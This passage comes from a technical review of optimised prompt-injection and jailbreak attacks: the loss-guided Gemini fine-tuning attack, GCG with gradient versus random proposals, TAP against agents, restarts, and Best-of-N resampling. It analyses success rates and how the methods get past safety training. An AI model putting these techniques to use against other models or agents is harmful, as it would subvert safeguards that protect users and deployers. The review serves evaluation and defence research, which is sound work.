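A text with a true rate of 30% would therefore show a best score near 53% without any improvement. The effect was probably smaller in the real experiment, because the text changed from one iteration to the next. A search that found its best text late had fewer rounds left to score it, and the earlier, weaker texts were less likely to score high by luck.

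The bias inflates the success rates of the control and the attack, but not those of the unaltered injections, which had one score per case and so no best round to choose. Part of the apparent gain from random changes could therefore be luck in scoring.

Comparing the attack with the control removes some of the bias, because both had 45 rounds, but it may not cancel exactly. The bias is largest for texts that work some of the time and disappears for those that always or never work. If following the loss produced many texts that worked almost every time, while the control produced many that worked half the time, the rule would inflate the control's success rate more, and the comparison would understate how much the loss helps. A different mix of texts could have the opposite effect.

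The usual remedy is to choose the best text using one set of replies and measure its success rate on a new set. Labunets and colleagues did something similar when they tested whether their texts worked on other models. Google offered 1.0 Pro under several names, which probably referred to the same model or very similar ones. The researchers took the texts they had found using one name and scored them five more times using another.

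On this sibling version of 1.0 Pro, the unaltered injections succeeded 41.0% of the time, the control's texts 64.5%, and the attack's texts 87.5%. The control and attack scores were both slightly higher than the original 61.3% and 82.0%, whereas they should have been lower if luck had greatly inflated the originals. The gap between the control and the attack was 23.0 points, compared with 20.7 in the main test. Repeating the test at a setting that makes the model's replies vary as little as possible gave success rates of 62.5% for the control and 88.0% for the attack.

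So the loss made a real difference on 1.0 Pro. In the new scores, the control still led the unaltered injections by 23.5 points, so most of its earlier lead was real. Random changes, a clearer starting text and the choice of the best result produced stronger injections even though the program had no access to the loss.

There is no equivalent check for 1.5 Flash. Labunets and colleagues tested the texts they found on Flash against other Gemini models, but did not report rescoring them on a sibling version of Flash. Flash's 65.3% and 43.8% are therefore less certain than the figures for 1.0 Pro, and luck may account for more of them.

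### What carried over to other Gemini models

An attack can look general if its texts also work on models they were not optimised on. Labunets and colleagues reported that texts optimised on Flash transferred especially well. Earlence Fernandes, one of the researchers, said in an article carried by Creative Collaboration that an attack computed for one Gemini model would probably work on another. The transfer rates are much more informative when compared with the control's, which show how well texts found without the loss worked on the same models.

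| Model searched | Model tested | Unaltered | Control | Attack | Added by the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Pro | 1.0 Pro, sibling version | 41.0% | 64.5% | 87.5% | 23.0 points |
| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Flash | 29.5% | 45.0% | 56.0% | 11.0 points |
| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Pro | 33.5% | 53.0% | 63.5% | 10.5 points |
| 1.0 Pro | 2.0 Flash | 45.5% | 82.5% | 86.5% | 4.0 points |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.0 Pro | 39.5% | 71.5% | 72.0% | 0.5 points |
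| 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 31.5% | 55.5% | 60.5% | 5.0 points |
| 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 48.0% | 85.5% | 89.0% | 3.5 points |

The attacks transferred best to Gemini 2.0 Flash, the newest model tested. Texts optimised on 1.0 Pro succeeded 86.5% of the time on 2.0 Flash, a higher rate than on 1.0 Pro. But the control's texts reached 82.5%, so the loss added only 4 percentage points. At the setting with the least variation in replies, both sets of texts reached 90.0%.

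Labunets and colleagues noticed that the two were indistinguishable on 2.0 Flash. They suggested that the newer model might be better at following instructions in general, including those an attacker has hidden. If so, almost any added text was enough to make it obey. The loss also had less room to help, because the control already succeeded in more than four out of five cases.

For texts that moved from 1.5 Flash to 1.0 Pro, the attack reached 72.0% and the control reached 71.5%, so the attack's high rate is not evidence of strong transfer. Across the versions and settings of 1.0 Pro, the difference ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 points. The loss may have added something, but far less than the 23 points it added when the search and the test used versions of the same model. A lack of room for improvement cannot explain these results, because the control was well below 100%.

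On 1.5 Flash and 1.5 Pro, texts optimised using the loss from 1.0 Pro kept a lead of about 11 points over the control, roughly half their lead on 1.0 Pro. This suggests that following the loss finds some improvements that would strengthen an injection against many models, and others that exploit details of the model that supplied the loss and don't transfer.

Small differences in this table may be noise, because each transfer result comes from only five rounds of scoring, and standard deviations reach 7 points for some of the control's results. The control's texts from Flash scored 71.5% on 1.0 Pro, while its texts from 1.0 Pro scored only 61.3% on that same version in the main test, even though the researchers had picked those texts for working on that model. At the setting with less variation, the control's rates on the different versions of 1.0 Pro were all between 62% and 64%, so much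 of this difference is probably noise.

### Where the attack struggled

The attack's success rate depended heavily on the hidden instruction's purpose. It was lowest when the instruction was meant to send the user to a fake website to reset a password, at about 10% on 1.5 Flash and 20% on 1.0 Pro. Labunets and colleagues think that Google had trained the models to resist phishing. They did not test this explanation, but it fits with both models resisting the same type of case.

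The models differed more on injections that tried to make Gemini give the wrong output for a short Python program. The attack succeeded about 80% of the time on 1.0 Pro but only 40% on Flash, possibly because Flash, the newer model, was better at working out what the code did. In every other category, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time on both models. The categories divide up only 40 cases, so the exact percentages matter less than the large gap between phishing and the rest.

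Even an attacker who could see the loss failed in most of the phishing cases. Seeing the loss helps an attacker find a better text if there is one the search can reach, but the search may find nothing useful if training has made the wanted reply very unlikely. The attack did well mostly in cases involving misleading summaries and other wrong answers, where a model is less likely to recognise the request as harmful. A safeguard that looks for dangerous content would also have trouble with these cases, since a false summary can look ordinary to anyone who hasn't read the original.

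Google had earlier reported much lower success rates for optimised injections. In a test described in its Gemini 1.5 report, attacks developed with 15 million queries and internal access to the model extracted sensitive information between 0% and 9% of the time. Labunets and colleagues point out that Google looked for one text that would work across many cases, whereas they optimised a separate text for each case, which is easier. The attacks also had different goals, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

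Labunets and colleagues contrast Google's 15 million queries with their own 90 per case, but the difference in effort is smaller than that. Each of the 90 queries to the fine-tuning service scored a large batch of candidates, so the search examined tens of thousands of texts per case. This is still far fewer than 15 million, but Google's total was for texts meant to work everywhere.

### What has happened to the models and the service

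Labunets and colleagues told Google about the problem on 18 November 2024. When the press covered the findings in March 2025, Google gave only a general statement about its work against prompt injection, as Android Authority reported. In early April 2025 Google restricted the settings that the attack relied on, which somewhat disadvantaged developers who use fine-tuning legitimately.

Google stopped supporting 1.0 Pro on 18 February 2025, according to its list of changes to the Gemini API, the interface through which developers use the models (Google, 2026). On 27 May 2025 it shut down the version of 1.5 Flash that Labunets and colleagues had attacked. This ended the fine-tuning service, because developers could not fine-tune any other model in the API. Google shut down the remaining 1.5 models on 29 September 2025 and 2.0 Flash on 1 June 2026.

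The Gemini API now offers Gemini 4 and no longer offers any of the models in the experiment. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how often similar injections would work on current models. The comparison between the attack and the control is still more useful, because it shows how much a search gains from a signal, but that gain could differ on a model trained differently.

In November 2025, Google promised in *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* (2025) that fine-tuning would return at some point. As of mid-October 2026, the list of changes did not mention its return. Google still offers fine-tuning on its separate platform for businesses, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains how to use it. An example in Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models* names Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from 2026.

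Labunets and colleagues ran their attacks only through the Gemini API, so their results don't show whether the business platform leaks a usable loss. The reviewers who accepted the paper for the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy noted that the results don't show this for other companies either. The researchers agreed and called for others to test whether the attack works elsewhere.

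## What happens when the signal is removed or degraded

In the Gemini control, random numbers replaced only the signal used to choose among candidates, since Labunets and colleagues had no gradients to propose them with. GCG uses the model both to propose candidates and to choose among them. These two uses need separate tests, because a search may depend heavily on one and hardly at all on the other.

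### Proposing candidates and choosing among them

GCG shortlists token swaps by using the gradient to estimate their effect on the loss, then chooses among them by measuring the exact loss. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, call these the guiding step and the greedy step.

For a swap at one position, the estimate is

predicted change in loss ≈ g · (e_new − e_old)

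Here e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the two tokens (the lists of numbers the model uses to represent them), and g is the gradient of the loss at e_old. The formula extends the slope at the old token in a straight line to the new one. This is accurate for small changes, but replacing "cat" with "parliament" is a large change, and the real loss may be far from that line. The greedy step catches such errors because the program compares exact losses and chooses a better swap over one that only looked promising.

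The value of good proposals also depends on how many candidates the attacker can test. Suppose 5% of random swaps lower the loss, compared with 10% of swaps chosen using the gradient. With ten candidates per round, the chance that at least one helps is 40% for random swaps and 65% for gradient-chosen ones. With 200 candidates, at least one is practically certain to help in either case. The gradient could matter again late in a search, when improvements are rare. If the rates fall to 0.1% and 0.2%, the chances with 200 candidates are 18% and 33%.

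### Random proposals in place of the gradient

Pandya and colleagues investigated why GCG fails against SecAlign, the defence that kept GCG's loss high. They compared GCG with a version not guided by the gradient, and the two average loss curves were almost identical. The mean difference between guided and unguided searches was between −0.2 and 0.7 in three comparisons, with standard deviations of 2.5 to 8.4. Individual searches could therefore turn out quite differently with and without the gradient, but the differences roughly cancelled out.

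This result concerns the gradient of one loss. Pandya and colleagues also built an attack that measures the model's attention to the hidden instruction, and it beat the same defence much more often than GCG did. GCG's failures were therefore due at least partly to the loss it optimised.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, repeated the comparison on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. They used AgentDojo, a simulated environment that covers office tasks, banking, travel booking and messaging on Slack. For each of these four kinds of work, they paired each of five ordinary user tasks with each of four malicious ones, giving 80 pairs in total. An attack succeeded if the malicious action happened in the simulation, such as sending an email or moving money, so nobody had to judge the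 wording of a reply. They ran each search four times per pair with different random choices, and tried each resulting injection six times.

Their version of GCG changed the tokens around a fixed instruction to lower the loss on a sentence in which the agent agrees to carry out that instruction. For the random test, they replaced the gradient's proposals with random ones and left the rest of the search unchanged. They called this variant "random signal", although it still used the loss to choose among candidates.

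The test used Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and only the Slack and office tasks. Random proposals succeeded about 33% of the time and gradient proposals about 25%, and random proposals also broke more of the pairs at least once. These two sets contain 40 pairs, so sampling alone could put each figure off by about 7 points. The gap is too small to show that random proposals are better, but it makes a large benefit from the gradient unlikely on this model.

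The search still helped. A plain instruction without any search worked about 25% of the time on the Slack tasks and almost never on the office tasks, an average of 12% or 13%. Both versions of GCG at least roughly doubled that average.

Jailbreaks show a similar pattern. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) tested a search that makes random token swaps and keeps the candidate with the lowest loss. On Llama-2-7B, it succeeded on 42% of requests (±4 points), compared with 45% (±5 points) for GCG. Both searches evaluated the same number of candidates, changed the same number of tokens and submitted one final string.

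The complete method, RAILS, reached 80%. It also uses a stricter loss and a different way of picking the final strings, so this result doesn't show that removing gradients improved the attack. RAILS keeps candidates from throughout the search and has a classifier check which ones draw a harmful answer, rather than submitting the string with the lowest loss. Removing the stricter loss lowered the success rate by only about 3 points, so most of the gain probably came from the final selection. This fits the earlier evidence that the text with the lowest loss is often not the most effective.

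Searches without gradients can also do badly. Nurlanov and colleagues list published results for BEAST, which builds its text from tokens to which a language model assigns high probability. On Llama 2, its success rate was 0%, compared with 43.9% for GCG. On Qwen-7B, BEAST did better than GCG, at 92.6% to 80.5%. The source of the candidate tokens can therefore affect success rates a great deal, even when the gradient can be replaced.

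### How much the gradient's ranking predicts

A more direct way to test the gradient is to check whether the swaps it ranks highly are the ones that help. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) did this on a task unrelated to attacks. It searched for texts that strongly activate a chosen direction inside Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to learn what that direction represents. The search used GCG, with activation strength in place of the usual loss.

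They returned to finished searches for 50 of these directions, generated new swaps along the way and recorded which ones improved the score. Within the gradient's shortlist, swaps near the top were barely more likely to help than those near the bottom. But the top-ranked swaps accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement, because the few that helped sometimes produced large gains. For a search that keeps only the best candidate in each round, an occasional large gain is worth more than many small ones.

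The gradient did better when Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary. Helpful swaps were then more common among the tokens it ranked highly. When they instead took candidates from the model's own predictions, many helpful ones, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, had some of the worst gradient ranks. The gradient is therefore useful for ruling out large parts of the vocabulary but much less useful for ranking the remaining tokens.

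If precise rankings matter so little, an approximate gradient should work nearly as well as the real one. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) trained a linear formula to predict the gradient from the model's internal state, which avoids the slow backward pass that normally computes it. They used the predicted gradients in GCG but still chose candidates by their exact loss. For comparison, they also tested a blind suffix, which is random tokens added to the request without any search.

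| Model and set of requests | Blind suffix | GCG, real gradient | GCG, predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 5.9% | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, JailbreakBench | 1.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, HarmBench | 8.1% | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, JailbreakBench | 6.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% |

The predicted gradients did at least as well as the real ones in all four comparisons, although the margins of error overlap. On the newer Qwen3-4B, neither version of GCG got above 5%. The predictions also let the program produce attacks 1.5 to 3 times as fast.

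The blind suffix shows that random text alone does not explain these results. As Ciosek and colleagues point out, it does not isolate what the gradient adds, because it removes both the gradient-based proposals and the choice among them by loss. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) uses a baseline with the same limitation. In each round, the baseline replaces every token in the added string at random, and it stops if the model gives a wrong answer, so no round builds on the one before. If GCG beats such a baseline, choosing by loss could explain the entire difference. The predicted gradients don't test random proposals either, because Ciosek and colleagues fitted the formula to real gradients and its output still contains information from them.

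In the same study, predicted gradients did much worse when the attack had no step to correct them. Ciosek and colleagues ran a second attack that changes the embeddings directly, without looking for real tokens to match. The program moves the embeddings in the direction of the gradient and does not compare candidates. With ten moves on Qwen2.5-3B, the attack succeeded on 72.1% of requests with real gradients and 18.7% with predicted ones. On Llama-2-7B, the figures were 49.3% and 15.4%. Going from one move to ten on Qwen2.5-3B raised the success rate from 24.5% to 72.1% with real gradients, but only from 11.6% to 18.7% with predicted ones. Ciosek and colleagues think that the errors build up from one move to the next. In GCG, the program can use the exact loss to reject a bad proposal before acting on it.

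### Results in favour of gradients

Other researchers have improved GCG by using the gradient more carefully, which suggests that the gradient contains useful information. Xu and colleagues argue that GCG ranks swaps badly because its score combines how well a swap points in the direction that lowers the loss with how far it moves. A swap that points 60 degrees away from that direction but moves three times as far scores higher than one that points exactly the right way, even though a straight-line estimate is less reliable over longer moves. When Xu and colleagues gave priority to direction, their attack succeeded more often and needed fewer iterations. GCG's poor results compared with random proposals may therefore be partly due to how it uses the gradient.

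Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, used the gradient for a decision that GCG leaves to chance, namely which positions to change. Over 1,000 iterations of ordinary GCG, they noticed that the winning swaps usually replaced tokens whose own gradient was positive, a sign that the current token was pushing the loss up. Their method, MAGIC, changes only those positions and can change several at once. On Llama-2-7B it succeeded on 74% of requests, compared with 54% for GCG, and ran up to 1.5 times as fast. (Their introduction gives 80%, but the results table and the abstract give 74%.)

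Part of the 20-point gain comes from MAGIC changing more tokens per round, rather than from the gradient. An earlier method in the same table, which updates several tokens in a different way, reached 72%. The choice of positions may therefore have added little to the success rate and mostly improved speed. GCG already succeeded at least 92% of the time on three other models, which left little room for improvement.

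In *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) found another sign that gradient quality matters. To save memory, they attacked models whose weights they had rounded to four bits. GCG got harmful answers to 25% of their requests on Llama-3-8B at higher precision, but to none on the rounded version. They suggest that rounding made the gradient less accurate. But rounding also changes the model and its losses, so the drop could have other causes. A one-hour limit also left GCG little time to recover from poor proposals.

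In the interpretability task, GCG found a stronger text than BEAST for 56.4% of the 486 directions that Cardoso and colleagues tested. GCG did best in the model's early layers, while BEAST did slightly better in the last ones. The advantage is modest, and the two searches differ in more than whether they use the gradient.

These results suggest that gradients contain real but noisy information, which can make a search faster and sometimes more successful. However, none of the results comes from comparing gradient proposals with random ones while holding everything else fixed. Studies that made that comparison found little or no benefit from gradients.

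### Random choice in place of the loss

Turbal and colleagues tested the other half of the process, choosing among the candidates. Their attack, Greedy Coordinate Diffusion, needs no gradients. It gets its proposals from a diffusion language model, which can fill in blanks anywhere in a text and tends to suggest tokens that keep it readable. The attack then scores the candidates using the target model and keeps the one with the lowest loss, as GCG does. In one experiment, they kept the diffusion model's proposals but picked among them at random.

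| Llama-3-8B | Choice by loss | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that produced the exact target opening | 100% | 0% |
| Average of the lowest loss in each run | 0.073 | 2.276 |

If these losses cover the whole target, they correspond to probabilities of about 93% and 10%. If they are averages per token, as is common in such software, the difference is much larger. The losses already differed after the first step, at about 2.0 and 3.0. Turbal and colleagues recorded the lowest loss from any step, so the random version was judged by its best result, which was still much worse.

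The same study includes ordinary GCG on the same model, where the lowest loss averaged 0.288. Replacing the gradient's proposals with the diffusion model's was associated with a drop to 0.073, whereas no longer choosing among the proposals raised the loss to 2.276. The comparison with GCG is rough, because the diffusion method writes a whole prompt and GCG only adds to the request, but removing the choice still changed the loss by far more.

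The drop from 100% to 0% is in how often the attack produced the exact opening, which is a stricter test than getting a harmful answer. The full attack, which chooses by loss, produced the opening on 100% of requests but got harmful answers to 85.4%. Turbal and colleagues don't report how many harmful answers the random version got, so it may have got some. A related method that relies mainly on sampling from a diffusion model, and chooses less strictly at each step, succeeded on 22.9% of requests against the same target.

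Choosing by loss also lets the search try many more texts. At each step the program scores a batch of candidates and keeps the best, while a random pick amounts to trying one. Some of the gap between the two versions may therefore come from the number of texts tried rather than from building on earlier progress. A third version could separate these effects by scoring the same number of independent texts and keeping the best.

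Choosing at random reduced the attack's success much less on Gemini, where many of the injections already worked to some extent before the search began. By contrast, a model trained to refuse is very unlikely to produce a particular opening by chance. A search is therefore likely to depend more on feedback when its goal is harder.

### A search guided by an unreliable judge

An attacker who sees only text must rely on a worse signal than the loss. Hofer and colleagues tested such an attack, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), alongside GCG. In TAP, one language model writes injections and another rates the agent's response to each on a scale from 1 to 10. The program keeps the best-rated injections, and the first model writes new versions of them. In their test, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the injections and the smaller GPT-5-mini rated the responses.

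Because AgentDojo records what the agent did, the judge's verdicts could be checked. On Qwen3-4B, the judge had a recall of 100%, meaning it recognised every successful attack. Its precision was only 52.3%, so almost half of the attacks it approved had failed. Its overall accuracy was 53.1%. These figures imply that it approved about 98% of the attacks, so its approval was almost no help in telling successful attacks from failed ones.

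TAP nevertheless clearly beat GCG on that model:

| Success rate on Qwen3-4B | GCG | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| A separate injection for each pair | 23.0% | 44.6% |
| One injection text for many tasks | 24.1% | 45.2% |

The judge may have been more useful during the search than the accuracy of its verdicts suggests. The program compared ratings on a ten-point scale, and a judge can rank two injections correctly while rating both too highly. The search also stopped once the ratings were good enough, so if Hofer and colleagues checked mainly finished attacks, the judge would already have rated most of them highly. Its errors were also the less harmful kind for a search, because a judge with perfect recall never rejects an injection that works, although it may end the search too soon by accepting one that doesn't.

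Besides the rating, TAP showed GPT-5 the agent's full response and any tools the agent had tried to use, so GPT-5 could work out what had gone wrong. GCG's signal was exact, but it measured the probability of one sentence of agreement, and an agent can agree to something and then fail to do it. An exact signal of this kind can be less useful than rougher feedback on what the agent did. Hofer and colleagues still found that the sentence of agreement was a better target than the tool command itself.

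Qwen3-4B was also easy to attack with the kind of text that GPT-5 writes. A generic injection often succeeded on the first attempt, before the judge's ratings could have any effect. On GPT-5 itself, the judge was right 85.9% of the time, mostly because it correctly rejected failures. This was more accurate than on Qwen3-4B, but TAP's success rate was much lower, at 4.5% to 4.7%, because GPT-5 was much harder to attack.

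Hofer and colleagues also replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini as the writer and kept the same judge. On Qwen3-4B, TAP's success rate fell from 44.6% to 36.6% with a separate injection for each pair. With one text for many tasks, it fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, well below GCG's 24.1%. Some of this drop may come from refusals, since GPT-5-mini declined to write an attack more often than GPT-5 did. Either way, TAP's advantage depended heavily on which model wrote its proposals. It also depended on the type of work, since GCG matched or beat TAP on the office tasks when each used one text for many tasks.

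### Whether choosing by feedback matters more than gradients

For searches that change one token at a time and can score many candidates, the evidence suggests that using the loss to choose among candidates matters more than using the gradient to propose them. Replacing the gradient with random proposals lowered the success rate by 3 points in one study and had no measurable effect in another, while choosing among candidates at random stopped a search from reaching its target at all. The disadvantage of seeing losses but not gradients is therefore fairly small. In other attacks, the source of the proposals can matter much more. When TAP used one text for many tasks, changing the model that wrote the injections changed the success rate fourfold on Qwen3-4B and nearly twelvefold on GPT-5, from 0.4% with the weaker writer to 4.7% with the stronger.

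The comparison is also somewhat unequal. A search with random proposals still gets feedback on every candidate, whereas a search with random choice gets none, so the second change was always likely to do more harm. A fairer comparison would remove only part of the feedback, for example by giving the program the loss of only a few candidates per round. Good proposals might then become much more valuable, because the program would have so few to choose from.

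Most of the models in these tests were small, with 2 to 8 billion weights. On a model with stronger training against attacks, helpful swaps may be so rare that random proposals seldom include one. The tests used few cases, with 40 task pairs for the random proposals on Qwen3-4B and 48 requests in the main experiments with the diffusion method. They also measured different things, from an email that an agent sent to the exact opening of a reply.

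No study in this group removed each use of the signal separately and then both together on the same model and cases. That would take four versions of one search, with candidates proposed by gradient or at random, then chosen by loss or at random. Until someone runs all four, estimates of the relative size of the two effects depend on comparing experiments that differ in many other ways.

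## Restarts, starting points and repeated attempts

A search that chooses its candidates by loss can still fail because of a poor starting point. Attackers respond by trying again, and papers often use "restart" for several different ways of doing so. An attacker can do a true restart from a new starting point, resample, sometimes with trivial changes to the input, or start from a text that already worked on another request. The last method lets the new search build on some of the earlier one's progress.

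### Why a search gets stuck

Suppose a text has a loss of 2.0 and two of its tokens matter. Replacing the first raises the loss to 2.3, replacing the second raises it to 2.4, and replacing both lowers it to 1.1. A program that changes one token at a time and keeps only improvements will never find the better pair, because it is stuck at a local minimum. A restart may avoid this, because a search from another starting point can take a different path. If 30% of starting points lead to a working text, the chance that at least one search succeeds rises from 30% with one starting point to 83% with five.

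Restarts divide a fixed computing budget among several searches. Five searches get a fifth of the iterations each and may all stop too early, so restarts help only if searches tend to stall well before the budget runs out. That may be why the attack on Gemini 1.5 Flash improved after each restart while the one on 1.0 Pro did not.

Hofer and colleagues suspect that several varied restarts may work better against agents than one longer search, because running four searches succeeded on many more task pairs than a typical single search did. They did not compare the two approaches with equal computing time. They also suggest that optimising one injection for many tasks helps a search escape local minima, which would explain why GCG did no worse with a shared injection than with a separate one for each pair.

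### Starting from an earlier success

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, measured the effect of a better starting point. They put each request into a handwritten prompt and added a string of tokens. A program then changed the string at random and kept any change that made a compliant first word more likely. For difficult requests, they started the search from a string that had worked on an easier one. The test used 50 requests, and a reply counted as a success only if GPT-4 gave it the top score of 10.

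| Model | Handwritten prompt alone | With search | With search from an earlier success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |

(The paper's text gives 48% for the search on Llama-2, but its results table gives 50%.)

On Llama-2, the better starting point doubled the success rate, probably because different requests present many of the same obstacles. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that a string optimised for one request often works on others, and Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed the same, so some of these searches needed little further optimisation. With a good start on Llama-3, most requests took fewer than 200 iterations. That count excludes the earlier search that produced the starting string, so this approach saves iterations overall only for an attacker with many requests.

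A good starting point did not help much against R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. The handwritten prompt worked on 8% of requests, and starting the search from an earlier success raised this only to 12%. A different handwritten prompt reached 90% without any search. R2D2's training had covered requests followed by an optimised string, so it hindered attacks from every starting point of that kind.

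All of these models are now old, and their success rates are weak evidence about current models. The comparison on Llama-2 is still useful because the model, the requests and the search method stayed the same. It shows that a search can fail on half of the requests even when working strings exist for all of them.

### What repeated attempts add

Suppose each try on a case succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent. The chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so

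success after k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 5% and k = 20, the result is 64%. The formula applies to restarts as well as resampling, as long as the attacker learns nothing from one try that changes the next.

The formula also assumes that every request is equally hard. If half of the requests have a 10% chance per try and the other half have none, the average is still 5%. After 20 tries, 88% of the vulnerable requests will have succeeded and none of the others, which makes 44% overall. No number of tries would raise this above 50%. For a given average, unequal cases always give a lower result than the formula, because further tries are wasted on requests that have already succeeded.

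Andriushchenko and colleagues cite an earlier attack that rewrites requests in persuasive language. It succeeded on Llama-2-7B 46% of the time with one try and 92% with ten. If all requests were equally hard and the tries were independent, ten tries would succeed 99.8% of the time, leaving 0.2% of requests unbroken instead of 8%. Both figures fit a mixture in which the attack has a 50% chance per try on 92% of requests and no chance on the rest. Many other mixtures would fit as well, so this doesn't prove that any request was impossible to break.

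The formula also overestimates the success rate of the fictional-story attack on Vicuna. It predicts 85% with five replies, but Nguyen and colleagues measured 66%.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also report results for 1, 10 and 100 "restarts" on Anthropic's Claude models, though these were mostly resamples. Token probabilities were not available for Claude, so the researchers could not run their search on it. Instead, they sent it a string they had optimised on GPT-4 and sampled a new reply each time. The table compares their results with the formula's predictions for equally hard requests.

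| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | Formula for 10 | 100 tries | Formula for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 2% | 12% | 18% | 48% | 87% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4% | 30% | 34% | 52% | 98% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 86% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 78% | 100% | 82% | 100% |

On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raising the number of tries from one to 10 produced no new successes, and raising it to 100 added only two. For almost every request, the attack either worked on the first try or failed on all 100. The predictions for Claude 2.0 and Haiku are rough, because 2% of 50 requests is just one request. Three other Claude models stayed at a 0% success rate through all 100 tries in this set-up.

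### Two attacks on GPT-5 with the same average

In a more recent example, Hofer and colleagues attacked GPT-5, one of the strongest models at the time, with TAP, the search guided by a second model's ratings. They ran four searches per task pair and tried each injection six times, for a total of 24 tries per pair.

| TAP on GPT-5 | One injection text for many tasks | A separate injection for each pair |
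|---|---|---|
| Average success per try | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Pairs broken at least once | 30% | about 14% |
| Formula for 24 tries | 68% | 67% |

(Hofer and colleagues label the second row as success at 4, counting searches. Four tries at 4.7% could break at most 18.8% of the pairs, so the 30% must also count the six trials of each injection.)

The two attacks had the same average success rate, but the shared text broke about twice as many pairs as the separate injections. It broke each of those pairs only about 16% of the time, while the separate injections broke their few pairs about a third of the time. A company that wants to know how many of its assistant's tasks are exposed would learn more from the 30% of pairs broken. The 4.7% average success rate is a better guide to the chance that one particular attack succeeds.

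Both figures are well below the formula's predictions. Unequal pairs explain much of the gap. The tries were also not fully independent, since six of them used the same injection. If a search produced a useless injection, all six tries with it were likely to fail.

### False successes also add up

The more attempts a judge scores per request, the more likely it is to record at least one false success. If it wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A model that never gives a harmful answer could then appear to fail on nearly two-thirds of requests. A judge that is accurate enough to score single replies may therefore be too inaccurate to measure success over 100 attempts.

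Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B without any attack, 100 times each, at an ordinary setting for random variation. With one reply per request, the success rate was 0% by every judge they used. With 100 replies, it depended on who was judging:

| How a reply counted as a success | Requests with at least one success in 100 replies |
|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
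| Grading by a language model | 50% |
| Reading by hand | about 42% |

Some of the replies that passed the refusal-phrase test were incoherent text containing words from the request. The figure from reading by hand rests on one author's subjective judgement, but it is close to the language model's figure. Resampling alone therefore seems to have produced harmful answers to roughly 20 of the 50 requests, all of which the model had refused when asked once. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that safety training may make harmful answers rare without ruling them out.

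The same problem casts doubt on one of the best-known results about restarts. In another of their attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote the opening words of Claude's reply. The reported success rate against Claude 2.0 was 92% with one try and 100% within ten. Against Claude 2.1, it was 14% with one try, 64% with ten and 100% with 100. But for Claude 2.1, the GPT-4 judge sometimes gave the top score to replies that agreed to help and then left every step blank. A rule based on refusal phrases gave 86% after 100 tries, and it also counted some of the same empty replies as successes. Claude 2.1 was clearly harder to break than Claude 2.0, but the evidence does not show that it eventually answered every request.

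### Best-of-N jailbreaking

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made resampling an attack in its own right. They repeatedly sent a model randomly altered versions of each request, for example with odd capitalisation, until one got a harmful answer. Each try was independent of the earlier ones. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time, while the attack succeeded on 41% of 159 requests within 100 tries and on 78% within 10,000. It succeeded on at least half of the requests for each of the eight text models they tested. Because success rises with the number of tries, limiting repeated attempts can serve as a defence.

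Altering the requests worked much better than resending them unchanged. With 500 tries, altered requests succeeded on 56% of the set for GPT-4o, 22 times the rate for unaltered ones, and on 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.5 times the rate. The successful alterations had nothing obvious in common. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful text again 100 times, it worked on average between 15% and 46% of the time, depending on the model, so many of the successes were due to luck and were not reliable jailbreaks.

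They read every reply that the automatic judge had flagged, which removed false successes but biased the count of broken requests downwards. The attack stopped at the first flagged reply, so if a person rejected that reply, the request counted as unbroken even though another try might have worked. They think this explains why the curves for some models flatten at high numbers of tries.

If all requests were equally hard, a success rate of 41% after 100 tries would mean practically 100% after 10,000. The real curve rises far more slowly, and Hughes and colleagues found that it roughly follows a power law:

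−log(success rate) = a · N^(−b)

Here N is the number of tries, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that b is about 0.28, so ten times as many tries roughly halves the left-hand side. The success rate after 1,000 tries would then be about 62%. For text, curves fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

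They also have direct evidence that requests differ in difficulty. They ranked the requests by how many tries each one took, and the rankings correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 for most pairs of models. Correlations with the circuit-breaker model were only 0.3 to 0.5, which suggests that this defence protects against a different set of requests.

### Predicting success at larger numbers of tries

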